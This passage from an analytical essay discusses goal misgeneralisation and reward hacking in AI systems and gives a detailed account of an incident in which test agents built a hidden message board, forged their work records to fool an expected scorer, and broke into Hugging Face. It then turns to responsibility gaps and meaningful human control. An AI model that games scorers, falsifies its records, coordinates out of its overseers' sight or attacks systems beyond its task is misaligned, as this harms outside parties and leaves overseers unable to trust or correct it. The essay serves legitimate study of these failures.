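| Be in the left-hand room | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
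| Be in the lit room, any weight | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Be in the lit room, no negative weight | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

Assuming the device always went left in training, its training scores are the same for both goals, so more data of that kind would not have separated them. Researchers who study goal misgeneralisation, where a system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal, test systems in new conditions for the same reason.

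The table covers only the goals that somebody thought of. If the left-hand room is also warmer, "be in the warmer room" scores the same as "be in the left-hand room" until someone moves the heater. MacDermott and colleagues have a version of the measure that searches a class of goals for the one that predicts best, but a person still has to choose what those goals may be about. If the class is too narrow, the search may miss the real goal, so they warn that a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal.

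The range of candidate goals can also be too wide. If it includes the goal of doing exactly what the system does, anything that behaves predictably gets the top score. This is why the device in the example is scored on the room it ends up in, not the turn it makes, and why MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes.

A high score shows that a goal predicts a system's behaviour well, not that the system has a mind or understands anything. The spring on the fire door doesn't choose anything, but if we describe it as choosing between pulling the door shut and leaving it open, it gets the maximum score for a single choice. It pulls every time, so the goal "keep the door shut" predicts its behaviour perfectly. Kenton and colleagues' test would exclude the spring, because it would go on pulling even if the door were rehung so that pulling held it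 open. The two tests are more useful together, because we can use one to find a goal that fits and the other to check whether the behaviour changes when it no longer serves that goal.

### Measurements on language models

When a language model books the wrong train, it is hard to tell whether it wasn't trying to book the right one or is just bad at reading timetables. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that accounts for a model's capabilities, so that a model counts as less goal-directed only if it fails to use an ability it has.

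For example, a model might add long columns of figures correctly when that is the whole task, but guess the total and overspend when asked to plan a holiday within a budget. Because the model can do the arithmetic, the mistake would count as a lack of goal-directedness under this measure.

The evaluation covered four main tasks and the leading models of the time from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, in that they did worse than their abilities allowed. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this result is not a reliable guide to current ones. The method will probably stay useful for longer, because it would let researchers check whether newer models succeed more often merely because they are more capable.

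However, the measure covers only the goal given in the task. A low score means the model isn't fully using its abilities on that task, which could be because it is careless or because it is using them for something else. A perfect score isn't conclusive either, since a model could pursue the task faithfully because doing so serves another aim. To detect a goal that diverges from the developers', someone would have to name a candidate goal and test for it too.

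*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of one agent's behaviour with an examination of its internals. After checking the agent's basic abilities, the researchers altered its environment in controlled ways. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, as mirroring a maze would, and with tasks where it had to reach one goal on the way to another. But its behaviour was affected by the difficulty of the task and by irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

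The agent coped with the harmless changes, which is evidence that it had not merely learned a fixed sequence of moves. But it also responded to the irrelevant cues, which suggests that it was partly reacting to things that look like goals, much as a dog trained to fetch a ball may run after an orange. A single success score would not have distinguished these two results.

The researchers also used "activation probes", small programs trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. They used these to look for information relevant to the goal before and after the agent reasoned about its next move. Such probes could help where behaviour fits two goals equally well. If a probe could read the position of the light from the wheeled device's internal state but not which room was on the left, we would have some reason to doubt that the device was aiming for the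 left. But information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, so we would still have to change that information and see whether the device turned.

How strongly a system pursues a goal is also separate from what sort of goal it can pursue. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents on several dimensions, including goal complexity and generality, the ability to work well across different roles, contexts and tasks. The wheeled device had the highest possible score for one choice during training, but would rank near the bottom on both dimensions. An assistant that can plan a conference, negotiate with hotels and rewrite the budget would rank much higher on both, even if it often lost track of what it was doing.

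Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that agents with more complex goals and greater generality can do more valuable work, and might replace human labour in some fields. Such agents are also harder to test. In a setup with two rooms and a light, a system has only a few plausible goals, and an afternoon of experiments can distinguish most of them. A conference assistant that always books the same hotel could be saving money, repeating a choice that once pleased its user, or favouring the hotel chain, and each possibility needs its own test.

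## Can training give a system a goal its developers did not intend?

Training could have given the conference assistant any of these habits or goals, because it rewards bookings and not the reasons behind them. Developers can't put an aim such as well-run conferences directly into a network, so they choose something measurable to stand in for it, perhaps the ratings that users give each booking. Training then makes the system more likely to repeat choices that scored better than expected. This works even if the network has no description of what the ratings are for.

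Training can produce an unintended goal in two ways. First, the stand-in itself may be flawed, so that a system can score well without doing what the developers want. Researchers call this reward hacking. The robot vacuum cleaner that hides when its bin is full would be an example, since hiding adds to its cleaning minutes. Second, even when the stand-in is right, a system may learn something else that fitted the training data equally well. This is goal misgeneralisation, and the wheeled device that learned to go left instead of towards the light is a simple case.

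Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system's score helps distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation. A system that hacks its reward still scores highly while behaving in a way nobody wanted, whereas one whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly in new conditions because it is competently pursuing something else. The distinction matters when repairing the system, since writing a better reward won't help if the reward was already right.

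### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues produced the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The best known uses the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth ten points, and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They wanted the agent to get the coin, and the reward matched that aim exactly.

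When the coin later appeared in random places, the agent still dealt with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. An agent that had merely failed to cope with the change would have died or got stuck, but this one used its skills to go somewhere other than the coin.

The agent did sometimes collect the coin, because the coin happened to be in its way. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent using the same method and found that it got the randomly placed coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right past it.

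When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. If the coin is even occasionally somewhere other than the end of the level, an agent that simply runs to the end loses points.

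The same remedy was less effective in a maze. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right-hand corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then moved the cheese around within a region near the corner, but the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. Developers therefore can't assume that a little variety will be enough, and they also have to guess which features to vary.

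It is harder to say what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. It might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply going right, so the researchers built levels with a wall it could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, which fits "go right" better than "reach the wall".

But the agent's network had two parts: an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were used in training to judge whether a move turned out better than expected. They were highest just before the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. The estimates therefore favoured stopping at the wall, but the actor's moves took the agent past it. Even for a small system, there may be no single answer to what its goal is.

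In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. They call this misgeneralisation only on the assumption that the agent was meant to collect lines, since its training didn't settle whether colour or shape mattered. The agent prefers yellow regardless of what anyone intended, but the gem is the wrong target only because of what the developers intended, much as a coin is the wrong coin only because of what a vending machine's owners want.

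Training can also turn a means into a goal. In one game, an agent earned points only by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers gave the agent levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, including those it had no use for, before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it had already collected.

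Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using Orseau and colleagues' test, which classifies a system as an agent or a device. A system meets the definition if it earns low reward in new conditions but the test still classifies it as an agent. Langosco's team tried the test on artificial paths across a grid. It gave a probability above 0.999 that a path leading reliably to the target's former location was an agent's, and a probability of 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a familiar route.

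They didn't make this calculation for CoinRun, because it quickly becomes unmanageable in complex environments. They also didn't reverse the controls to see whether the agent would learn to press the other button, as Kenton and colleagues' test would require. The agent found its way through levels it had never seen, so it had learned more than a sequence of moves. It is therefore a modest example of flexible pursuit of a goal, and it shows that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal.

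### When cheating pays

The agents in these experiments were small networks playing arcade games. Evidence about much larger systems comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems. The report includes a review of how some of OpenAI's models behaved during training.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could use but not read. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward, so training made this kind of behaviour more likely. In another task, the agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself complete control of the machine it was using, changed the time there and was also rewarded.

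OpenAI didn't mean to set tasks that agents could not do properly, but says such tasks are hard to avoid when training on that scale. Training on them is especially harmful because an honest attempt earns nothing, so any reward goes to a system that has broken the rules.

OpenAI looked for such cases in the models' "chains of thought", the notes a model writes while it works. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the model chiefly responsible for the break-in. In most cases, the cheating model found answers on public websites or in earlier versions of files. OpenAI adds that developers sometimes want a model to find a shortcut, so it is difficult to decide which shortcuts count as cheating.

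These are OpenAI's findings about its own models, and no outside investigator has confirmed them. If they are right, they establish that reward hacking occurred, but not what the model learned from it. The model might have picked up a collection of tricks, each tied to a familiar kind of task. Or it might have acquired a general aim of getting a passing score by any available means, which would appear in new situations and through new methods.

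### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. An agent proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. A few days later, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

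OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI systems, to investigate with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found one another through a shared store of software packages, which they turned into an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

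The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into with the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer OpenAI let them work.

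Within hours, agents had discovered how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the one they expected, and some learned to forge parts of their records.

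METR thinks that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers. OpenAI says that they were looking for solutions. The two accounts overlap. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The system detected an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or attempts as the main motive for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and it warns that the two motives are hard to separate.

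An early report in Fortune (2026) suggested that the models did not know they were hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's findings a month later make the first claim hard to believe, since the agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

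### Passing a test that did not exist

METR uses words like "believed", "wanted" and "decided" to describe the agents. These words make the story easier to tell, but whether they are literally true is a separate question.

The strongest evidence that the agents were pursuing a goal is the amount of work they did because of a check that did not exist. Unlike a real check, it could not have influenced them directly by rejecting their answers until they tried something else. To explain why they kept working when they already had the flags, we have to mention the passing score they were trying to reach and their mistaken representation of the scorer. That explanation comes close to what Davidson calls a primary reason, though Searle would call it as-if intentionality.

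The agents also changed their methods when something blocked them. OpenAI replaced its software store on 6 July, after agents had taken it over and caused an outage. The replacement erased an earlier message board, but by 8 July agents had built another by a different method. These were new runs, so no individual agent had adapted to the loss of the old board, and OpenAI says the research model's training had overlapped with the period when that board existed. But agents did adapt within single runs. For example, when Hugging Face's automatic defences turned agents away, they looked for other ways in.

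If the agents did have a goal of passing, it diverged from what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The developers were measuring what each agent could do, so they wanted it either to break in as instructed or to fail. They wanted a pass only as evidence of ability, but the agents seem to have come to aim for the pass itself, as one would expect if training had often rewarded unearned passes.

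Some agents risked ruining their own attempts in order to gather information for others, which a desire to pass their own tests does not explain. One hesitated to end its run early for such an experiment because it still had a large budget, but eventually wrote "Sacrifice rational." Many of these agents thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. Another agent called off its experiment minutes before submitting because it concluded that the risk to its score outweighed the likely benefit.

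OpenAI believes the cooperation arose because it trains its models to work together through an official tool, and this training carried over to agents working on separate tasks and to channels nobody had provided. That would be misgeneralisation, in which a disposition that was right for an assigned team extended to agents outside it. Reward hacking may then have reinforced the disposition, because OpenAI also found rare cases in training where agents improvised their own channels and earned rewards by using them.

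### Lessons from a chimpanzee

A year before the incident, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, had urged caution about research into AI "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals). They compared this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

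The most famous of those apes was a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned to make many signs. After studying the recordings, the psychologist Herbert Terrace concluded that Nim was largely responding to prompts and copying what his teachers had just signed. A sceptic might similarly say that training had given OpenAI's agents a stock of responses, and that the broken tasks and the board full of messages from other agents triggered the wrong ones.

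Considerable evidence supports this. Many of the messages looked like assignments, and METR notes that agents may have taken them for instructions. The setting also mattered a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its agents the software and standing instructions from its coding product, and their tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level.

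The agents' scruples were also inconsistent. One agent, while using a computer that other agents had hacked, considered sending a researcher a polite email to ask for access to some data. It asked the board for permission, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. A system that cared only about passing would presumably have sent the email. The exchange looks more like a learned reaction to a familiar kind of wrongdoing, one that the less familiar wrongdoing around the agents had not triggered.

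Agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full record could have read those too. METR's best guess is that training caused this. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that scorers ignore them.

None of this rules out a goal, and a goal produced by training still counts as one. An employee who cuts corners to meet a target may stop when his manager tells him to, but he had the target all along. OpenAI's product instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds, so a fall in break-ins might only mean that the agents follow instructions when they get them. Many people who are clearly pursuing a goal also have inconsistent scruples.

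The comparison with Nim is weakest where the agents had to get things right to succeed. Nim could copy a sign without understanding it, and a hopeful teacher might credit him with understanding it. But text that only resembles hacking won't break into a company's computers, so the agents had to find out what worked. METR thinks that together they reached some results that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

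The warnings of Summerfield and colleagues apply better to the language of friendship and feeling in METR's report, such as the agents' "great excitement" and "peer altruism". One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it came across the board, which shows how it writes but not whether anything excited it. METR went beyond anecdotes and counted how many agents did what. But much of the counting was done by copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR found that they made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. So the evidence that the agents were trying to pass is considerably better than the evidence that they cared about one another.

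### Agents, scorer and staff

An actor-network theorist would object to looking only at what went on in the agents, since they did not carry out the attack on their own. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, written before the incident, draws on ANT to argue that criminologists should stop treating AI only as a tool. He wants them to study how AI agents interact, since the agents may learn from each other and coordinate in ways nobody programmed.

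Campedelli calls an AI agent's behaviour "deviant" if it departs from expectations about how the agent should function, including safety rules and users' expectations, whether or not it breaks a law. The message board was deviant in this sense from the first note. The definition is convenient because it can be applied without knowing what the agents were aiming at, but that also means it can't show whether their goals differed from what the developers intended or only the effects of their behaviour did.

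Latour's test is to consider what would have happened if something had been missing. By this test, the attack depended on several things. The agents would have had little to discuss on the board without the impossible tasks, and they might not have found one another without the shared store of software. They also needed login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet.

OpenAI's staff also played a part. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an earlier run of ExploitGym, in which agents were already using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After the outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the store and resumed testing on 7 July. At that point, the people in charge of incident response had not grasped that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in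 its products, to measure what the models could do without them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

This explains how the attack became possible better than an account that mentions only the agents, but it has trouble explaining the scorer. On Sayes's reading, ANT's nonhumans don't include purely symbolic things, and the check the agents feared was only ever an idea. It made a difference only because the agents represented it. An explanation of the attack has to list what took part and add that some of the participants had something like a belief and an aim. The participants also did not share one aim. The staff wanted to measure ability, the agents were trying to pass, and the store of software wasn't trying to do anything.

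Campedelli departs here from ANT, which spreads action across a network. He says he is interested in individual entities distinct from humans, and proposes that AI agents themselves have an agency with computational, social and legal dimensions. His definition locates much of the action in each machine.

One collective, however, might have had a goal. The message board was more like an army than a man with a gun, with coordinators, specialised teams and a way of vetoing proposals. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments during its active periods, and it complained about duplicated work. When a more promising line of attack appeared on 11 July, hundreds of agents switched to it. The group plausibly aimed to fool the scorer, beyond what any one member was doing. If so, Latour was right that an aim can belong to a combination, though this one includes only agents that could adjust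 to one another, and not the software store or the staff.

### How to find out

Several experiments could help show whether the agents have a goal or a set of learned responses. The simplest would be to tell them the truth, that the scorer checks only the flag. If they were trying to pass, we would expect them to submit the flag they have already worked out and stop. If they went on forging records and exploring other people's computers, trying to pass would no longer explain their behavior, and we would have to look for a habit or some other goal.

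Researchers could also give full marks to any agent that correctly reports that its task is impossible. An agent that wants to pass could then do so honestly, while one that had only learned to probe its surroundings whenever a tool failed would probably keep probing.

Researchers could also change how the situation looks without changing which actions are rewarded, for example by renaming the test, rewording the messages on the board or removing the signs that other agents are cheating. If these changes greatly altered the system's behaviour, that would support the sceptics, since a system with a steady aim should act much the same despite them. OpenAI's experiment with its product instructions can't settle this, because it both changed the setting and told the agents how to behave.

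Removing the board, the broken tasks or the shared store one at a time would show how much each contributed, which is what an actor-network theorist wants to know. But the results would fit either view of the agents themselves. An agent might fail to reach Hugging Face without the others' help and still be trying just as hard to pass. To decide between the two views, researchers would need to see whether the agent found a substitute for whatever they had removed.

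Finding the origin of the behaviour would require studying training. Developers could train two copies of a model, one with the tasks that rewarded cheating and one without, and compare them on problems unlike any the models had seen. OpenAI found that cheating increased during training, which is consistent with the idea that rewards instilled it, but without such a comparison the finding remains a correlation. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to ask whether such misbehaviour goes back to particular training runs and whether it emerged suddenly.

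Outsiders can't run most of these experiments on the research model, the one that matters most, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR was unable to question it. Outsiders can still test GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only about one in twenty of the agents involved.

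## What changes for developers if they cannot control what they build?

People use "out of control" to mean that developers failed to predict what a machine would do, that they cannot stop it, or, in a much older complaint, that technology as a whole has escaped its makers' control. OpenAI, for example, did not foresee that its agents would attack Hugging Face, but it was able to deactivate the research model afterwards. Each claim needs its own evidence and would mean something different for developers.

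### Technology in general and machines in particular

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most sweeping claim in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954. He argued that "technique", his term for all of a society's efficient methods, from assembly lines to advertising, develops by a logic of its own. Once an efficient method exists, people adopt it, then look for further methods to solve the problems it causes. Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He thought that societies mostly drift, accepting one innovation after another without asking what each commits them to. He also thought that people often adjust their ends to suit the means they already have, which he called "reverse adaptation".

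People's decisions have made lasting differences to technology, which we would not expect if technology as a whole followed its own course. France built dozens of nuclear reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers stopped making most of them. Ellul could answer that engineers found other chemicals, so technique carried on. But if every refusal counts as more technique, no decision could count against his theory. Winner's idea of drift is easier to believe, and it is less hopeless because people who are drifting can start to pay attention.

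Latour rejects both the view that technology is a neutral tool and the view that it follows its own destiny. He holds that makers have never fully controlled what they make. This is true as long as materials, users and other people contribute something the maker didn't plan, as they did with the door-closer and the weak glue. The claim is almost certainly correct, but it applies to everything people make, so it gives no reason to worry more about a learning machine than about a hinge.

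The remaining claim, that developers cannot control what they build, has to be investigated separately for each system. It is true of a system if its developers can't predict what it will do in situations that matter, or can't correct it when it goes wrong. Developers can have one of these abilities without the other, just as a forecaster can predict a storm but can't stop it, and a dog owner can hold on to the lead without knowing what has caught the dog's attention. The answer may change as developers improve their tests or give the system more freedom.

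### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias asked how learning machines affect who can be blamed. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual, whether written or commonly understood, transfers control and responsibility from maker to user by specifying what the thing will do. Sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss.

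Now suppose the vehicle learns by storing a picture of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that she didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can say that his algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

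1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Learning machines can change their own rules of behaviour while they operate, so their makers and operators can't fully predict or check what they will do.
3. For some of the harm these machines cause, makers and operators therefore aren't to blame.
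4. The machines aren't to blame either.
5. So nobody is to blame for that harm.

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that the debate about the gap relies on the fourth step as a further assumption. Most of Matthias's argument concerns the second step. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find the line that caused an error. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its developers have to infer this by trying out inputs. Some systems also keep learning while in use. For example, in a tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts, the control program has to detect that there is a conference on the 34th floor this week and stop sending lifts there when it ends. It learns by trial and error, so its developers must allow it to make mistakes. Matthias describes the developer's role as changing from "coder" to "creator of software organisms".

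His examples are not equally convincing. In one, the lifts leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. This is bad luck, but it's not obvious that anyone should be blamed, any more than for the vehicle on Mars. *Instrumental Robots* explains that a gap is morally troubling when it seems that somebody ought to be responsible, for example when an autonomous weapon does something that we would call a war crime if a soldier had done it.

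A better example is a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and injures a small child while running around the apartment. Even without predicting the galloping, its manufacturer could foresee that a robot that changes how it moves might run into a child. The same is true of a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. They can't predict which healthy patients will get a false alarm, but they chose which kind of mistake the program would make more often, and they should be able to defend that choice.

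Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind. He says that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but we often blame people for taking risks even when they couldn't have predicted the particular result. For example, we blame a man who races past a school at home time, though he doesn't know which child he might hit.

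### Blame for taking the risk

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents the argument as a dilemma in which we either accept learning machines along with harm that nobody is responsible for, or give up the machines' conveniences. But a developer can also release a machine and accept responsibility for doing so. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, imagines a device run by a randomising algorithm. Someone who uses it knowing that it is dangerous and unpredictable can be responsible for any harm it does, so unpredictability alone doesn't create a responsibility gap.

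Matthias almost concedes this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is surely the main point for developers, because they decide whether to release a system even if they don't control everything it does afterwards.

Releasing an unpredictable system is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a screening program misses fewer cancers than the doctors it replaces, its developers have tested it carefully, and the hospital tells patients about its errors. It will still miss somebody's cancer, and that patient may have nobody to blame. The same can happen to a patient who suffers a rare side effect of a good vaccine, so such cases are not new, though learning machines may make them more common.

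Nyholm discusses Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin's proposal for dealing with crashes of automated cars. Everyone who uses such a car takes the same risk, so it would be unfair to blame only those whose cars happen to hit somebody. Instead, all users would share responsibility through a tax or compulsory insurance. This might leave people dissatisfied because of what the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap". People want to see someone punished, but a robot is not fit for punishment, and perhaps no human deserves it. Danaher is probably right about what people want, but their wish to punish somebody doesn't show that anybody deserves punishment.

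Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This differs from the diagnosis in his 2004 paper. If the problem is that powerful companies ignore the rules, then someone is to blame, and the difficulty is holding them accountable.

### Children with rakes

Nyholm thinks philosophers have imagined responsibility gaps because they picture robots acting on their own. He accepts that robots act. An automated car pursues a goal using representations of its surroundings, obeys traffic rules, and defers to people who can stop or update it. But it isn't a responsible agent, because it can't defend its driving against criticism or change its mind in response. This puts it on the ladder of agency at the flexible pursuit of a goal, below answerability.

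He compares the car with a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. But if her father tells her to rake the leaves, and watches to make sure she does it his way, they are acting together, even if she does all the raking. When an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, we blame the adult, even if the child holds the gun. The car resembles the child with the rake, because other people choose where it goes, set the rules it follows and supervise it.

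On this account, some human is responsible, but it is hard to determine which one. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Google admitted "some responsibility" and promised to improve the software. That May, a man died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, collided with a truck that its sensors hadn't detected. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible", though it too promised an update.

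Nyholm suggests asking who can start or stop the car, whose preferences it follows when driving, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands broadly how it works. He finds Tesla's answer sensible when the person in the car is actually supervising it. But Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that crashes will be too rare to expect people to pay enough attention to prevent them. A driver who can stop the car might also not know that its sensors could miss a truck in strong sunlight, which Tesla was in a much better position to find out.

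The account also assumes that the machine's goals come from people. If the girl puts down her rake and starts burying the neighbour's tools, she and her father are no longer acting together. We might still blame him, but for failing to watch her. Similarly, a system whose goal has misgeneralised is no longer collaborating with its developers in this sense. They may be responsible because they trained it carelessly or ignored warnings. The case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack would have to rest on failures like these.

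Nyholm accepts that genuine responsibility gaps could appear if people completely lost control of advanced robots, so he insists that we design machines we can stop or update. But developers shouldn't escape blame merely by losing control. If they knowingly built a machine they might be unable to stop, they are responsible for that decision, even if they can do nothing about what follows.

### Is there a gap at all?

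In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2020) argues that there is no responsibility gap, so he disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt AI and with optimists who want to bridge the gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI creates a gap. But Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, reports that other philosophers accept that the gap exists, though some of them see little need for concern.

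Part of this disagreement is about the word "responsibility". *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* observes that some writers ask who deserves punishment, while others ask who has to explain and justify what happened. Developers can owe an explanation without deserving punishment. If their program gives a patient the wrong diagnosis, they can investigate the error, tell her what they found and correct the program, even if none of them was careless. Tigard therefore has a good case if he means that somebody nearly always has to explain and justify what happened. But a widow who asks whether anyone deserves blame for her husband's death may be asking a narrower question, and the answer may be no.

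Even when humans are clearly responsible, it may be unclear which ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* accepts that responsibility stays with the people who develop and use AI, but leaves open which of them should bear it. If a company buys a model from one developer, adapts it with data from another and gives it to an employee who had no say in either decision, each party can blame the others.

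### Meaningful human control

One response is to build systems so that people can still be held responsible for what the systems do. This idea developed in the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and diplomats demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase was popular, but engineers couldn't tell what it required them to build.

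In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define such control. They point out that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may know nothing about the target. Others may have the information but not understand what the system can do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a supervisor may be ineffective when a system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities.

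Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, from which Matthias also took his requirement of control. That theory belongs to a tradition that holds people responsible for actions with ordinary causes, provided they can control those actions rationally. Their account adapts the theory to actions that people carry out through machines, and sets two conditions.

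The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The "tracing" condition requires that people can trace what the system does back to at least one human involved in its design or use. According to *Many roads lead to Rome*, which applies the idea to computer programs that advise doctors, that person needs a proper moral understanding of the system.

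Tracking doesn't require anyone to steer. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with control in classical engineering, which depends on the causal link between a controller and a machine. If a robot carrying medicines around a hospital pulled over when staff came running with a patient on a trolley, it would be responding to a reason that matters to them, although nobody had pressed a button. A nurse who steers the robot with a joystick, using a camera that shows only the floor, may have less control of this kind even though she directs every movement.

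A system can meet one condition without the other. The robot might give way to patients even if no one at the hospital or the manufacturer understands what would make it stop doing so. Or an engineer might know that it ignores trolleys and approve it anyway. We can then trace the resulting accident to her, but the robot wasn't tracking the reasons that mattered.

This account of control is better than one that requires developers to predict everything. A father who asks his daughter to rake the leaves doesn't need to know which leaf she will start with. Similarly, developers can remain in control of a system that surprises them, as long as its choices depend on the right reasons.

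It is difficult to find out whether a system meets the tracking condition. The wheeled device would have seemed to meet it during training, since it always entered the lit room. Developers would need the same kind of tests that can reveal an unintended goal. Tracking is therefore a good description of what developers should aim for, but it gives them no new way to tell whether they have achieved it.

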